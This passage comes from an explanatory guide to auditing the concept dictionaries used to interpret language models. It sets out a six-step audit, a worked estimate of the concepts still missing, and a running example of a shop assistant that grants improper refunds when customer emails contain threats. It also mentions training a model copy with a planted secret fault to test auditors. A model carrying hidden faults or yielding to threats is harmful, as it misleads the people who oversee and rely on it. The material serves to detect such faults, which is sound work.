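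| 5 | Reports how much of the model's output the named concepts leave unexplained | Guide Labs reports a residual for Steerling, but counts unnamed concepts as explained |
| 6 | Runs the behavioural tests after every edit, and counts failures without sorting them by listed concept | Luo and colleagues used a scorer that didn't depend on their dictionary |

The order of the first two steps matters, because a person who has read a sensible list will find it harder to think of what is missing. The suppliers in step 2 should be of different kinds. For the shop, they might be a language model, the complaints team and an autoencoder trained on the assistant's own activity. Atlas, by contrast, used a single model to write the tags, filter the clusters and name them. The auditor should publish the estimate under both strict and loose matching, and treat it as a minimum if the suppliers are likely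 to miss the same concepts.

Step 4 lets the auditor estimate how good the search is. Suppose the auditor hides 20 concepts from a finished list, and colleagues who haven't been told what was hidden recover 15 of them, or 75%. They also find 12 concepts that affect the model but were never on the list. If the search finds real omissions at the same 75% rate, there were 16 in total and four remain. With only 20 hidden concepts, the true rate could be between about 51% and 91%, so between one and 12 omissions could remain.

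Even that range may be too optimistic, because somebody had already thought of the hidden concepts. Like the planted biases in Arcuschin and colleagues' audit, they are probably easier to find than real omissions. Hiding whole subjects instead of scattered concepts would make the test harder and more realistic. Another option is to train a copy of the model with a secret fault, as Bersia and Gaintseva did with secret words, and have someone outside the audit choose the fault.

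A single percentage is not enough for step 5, as the Steerling figures showed. The auditor should report separately how much comes from named concepts, from unnamed concepts and from the remainder, and where possible give these figures for the behaviour under investigation as well as for ordinary text.

The shop could discover its missing concept at several points. The complaints team could ask about threats in step 1 or put "threat" on its list in step 2. If everyone overlooks it, step 6 still has a good chance of finding the fault, because the shop can check each refund against its own rules without using any of the eight concepts. If 2% of emails contain threats, a random sample of 150 would include at least one about 95% of the time. The auditor would then read the emails behind the refunds that broke the rules, notice what they had in common, add "threat" to the list and run the tests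 again on new emails.
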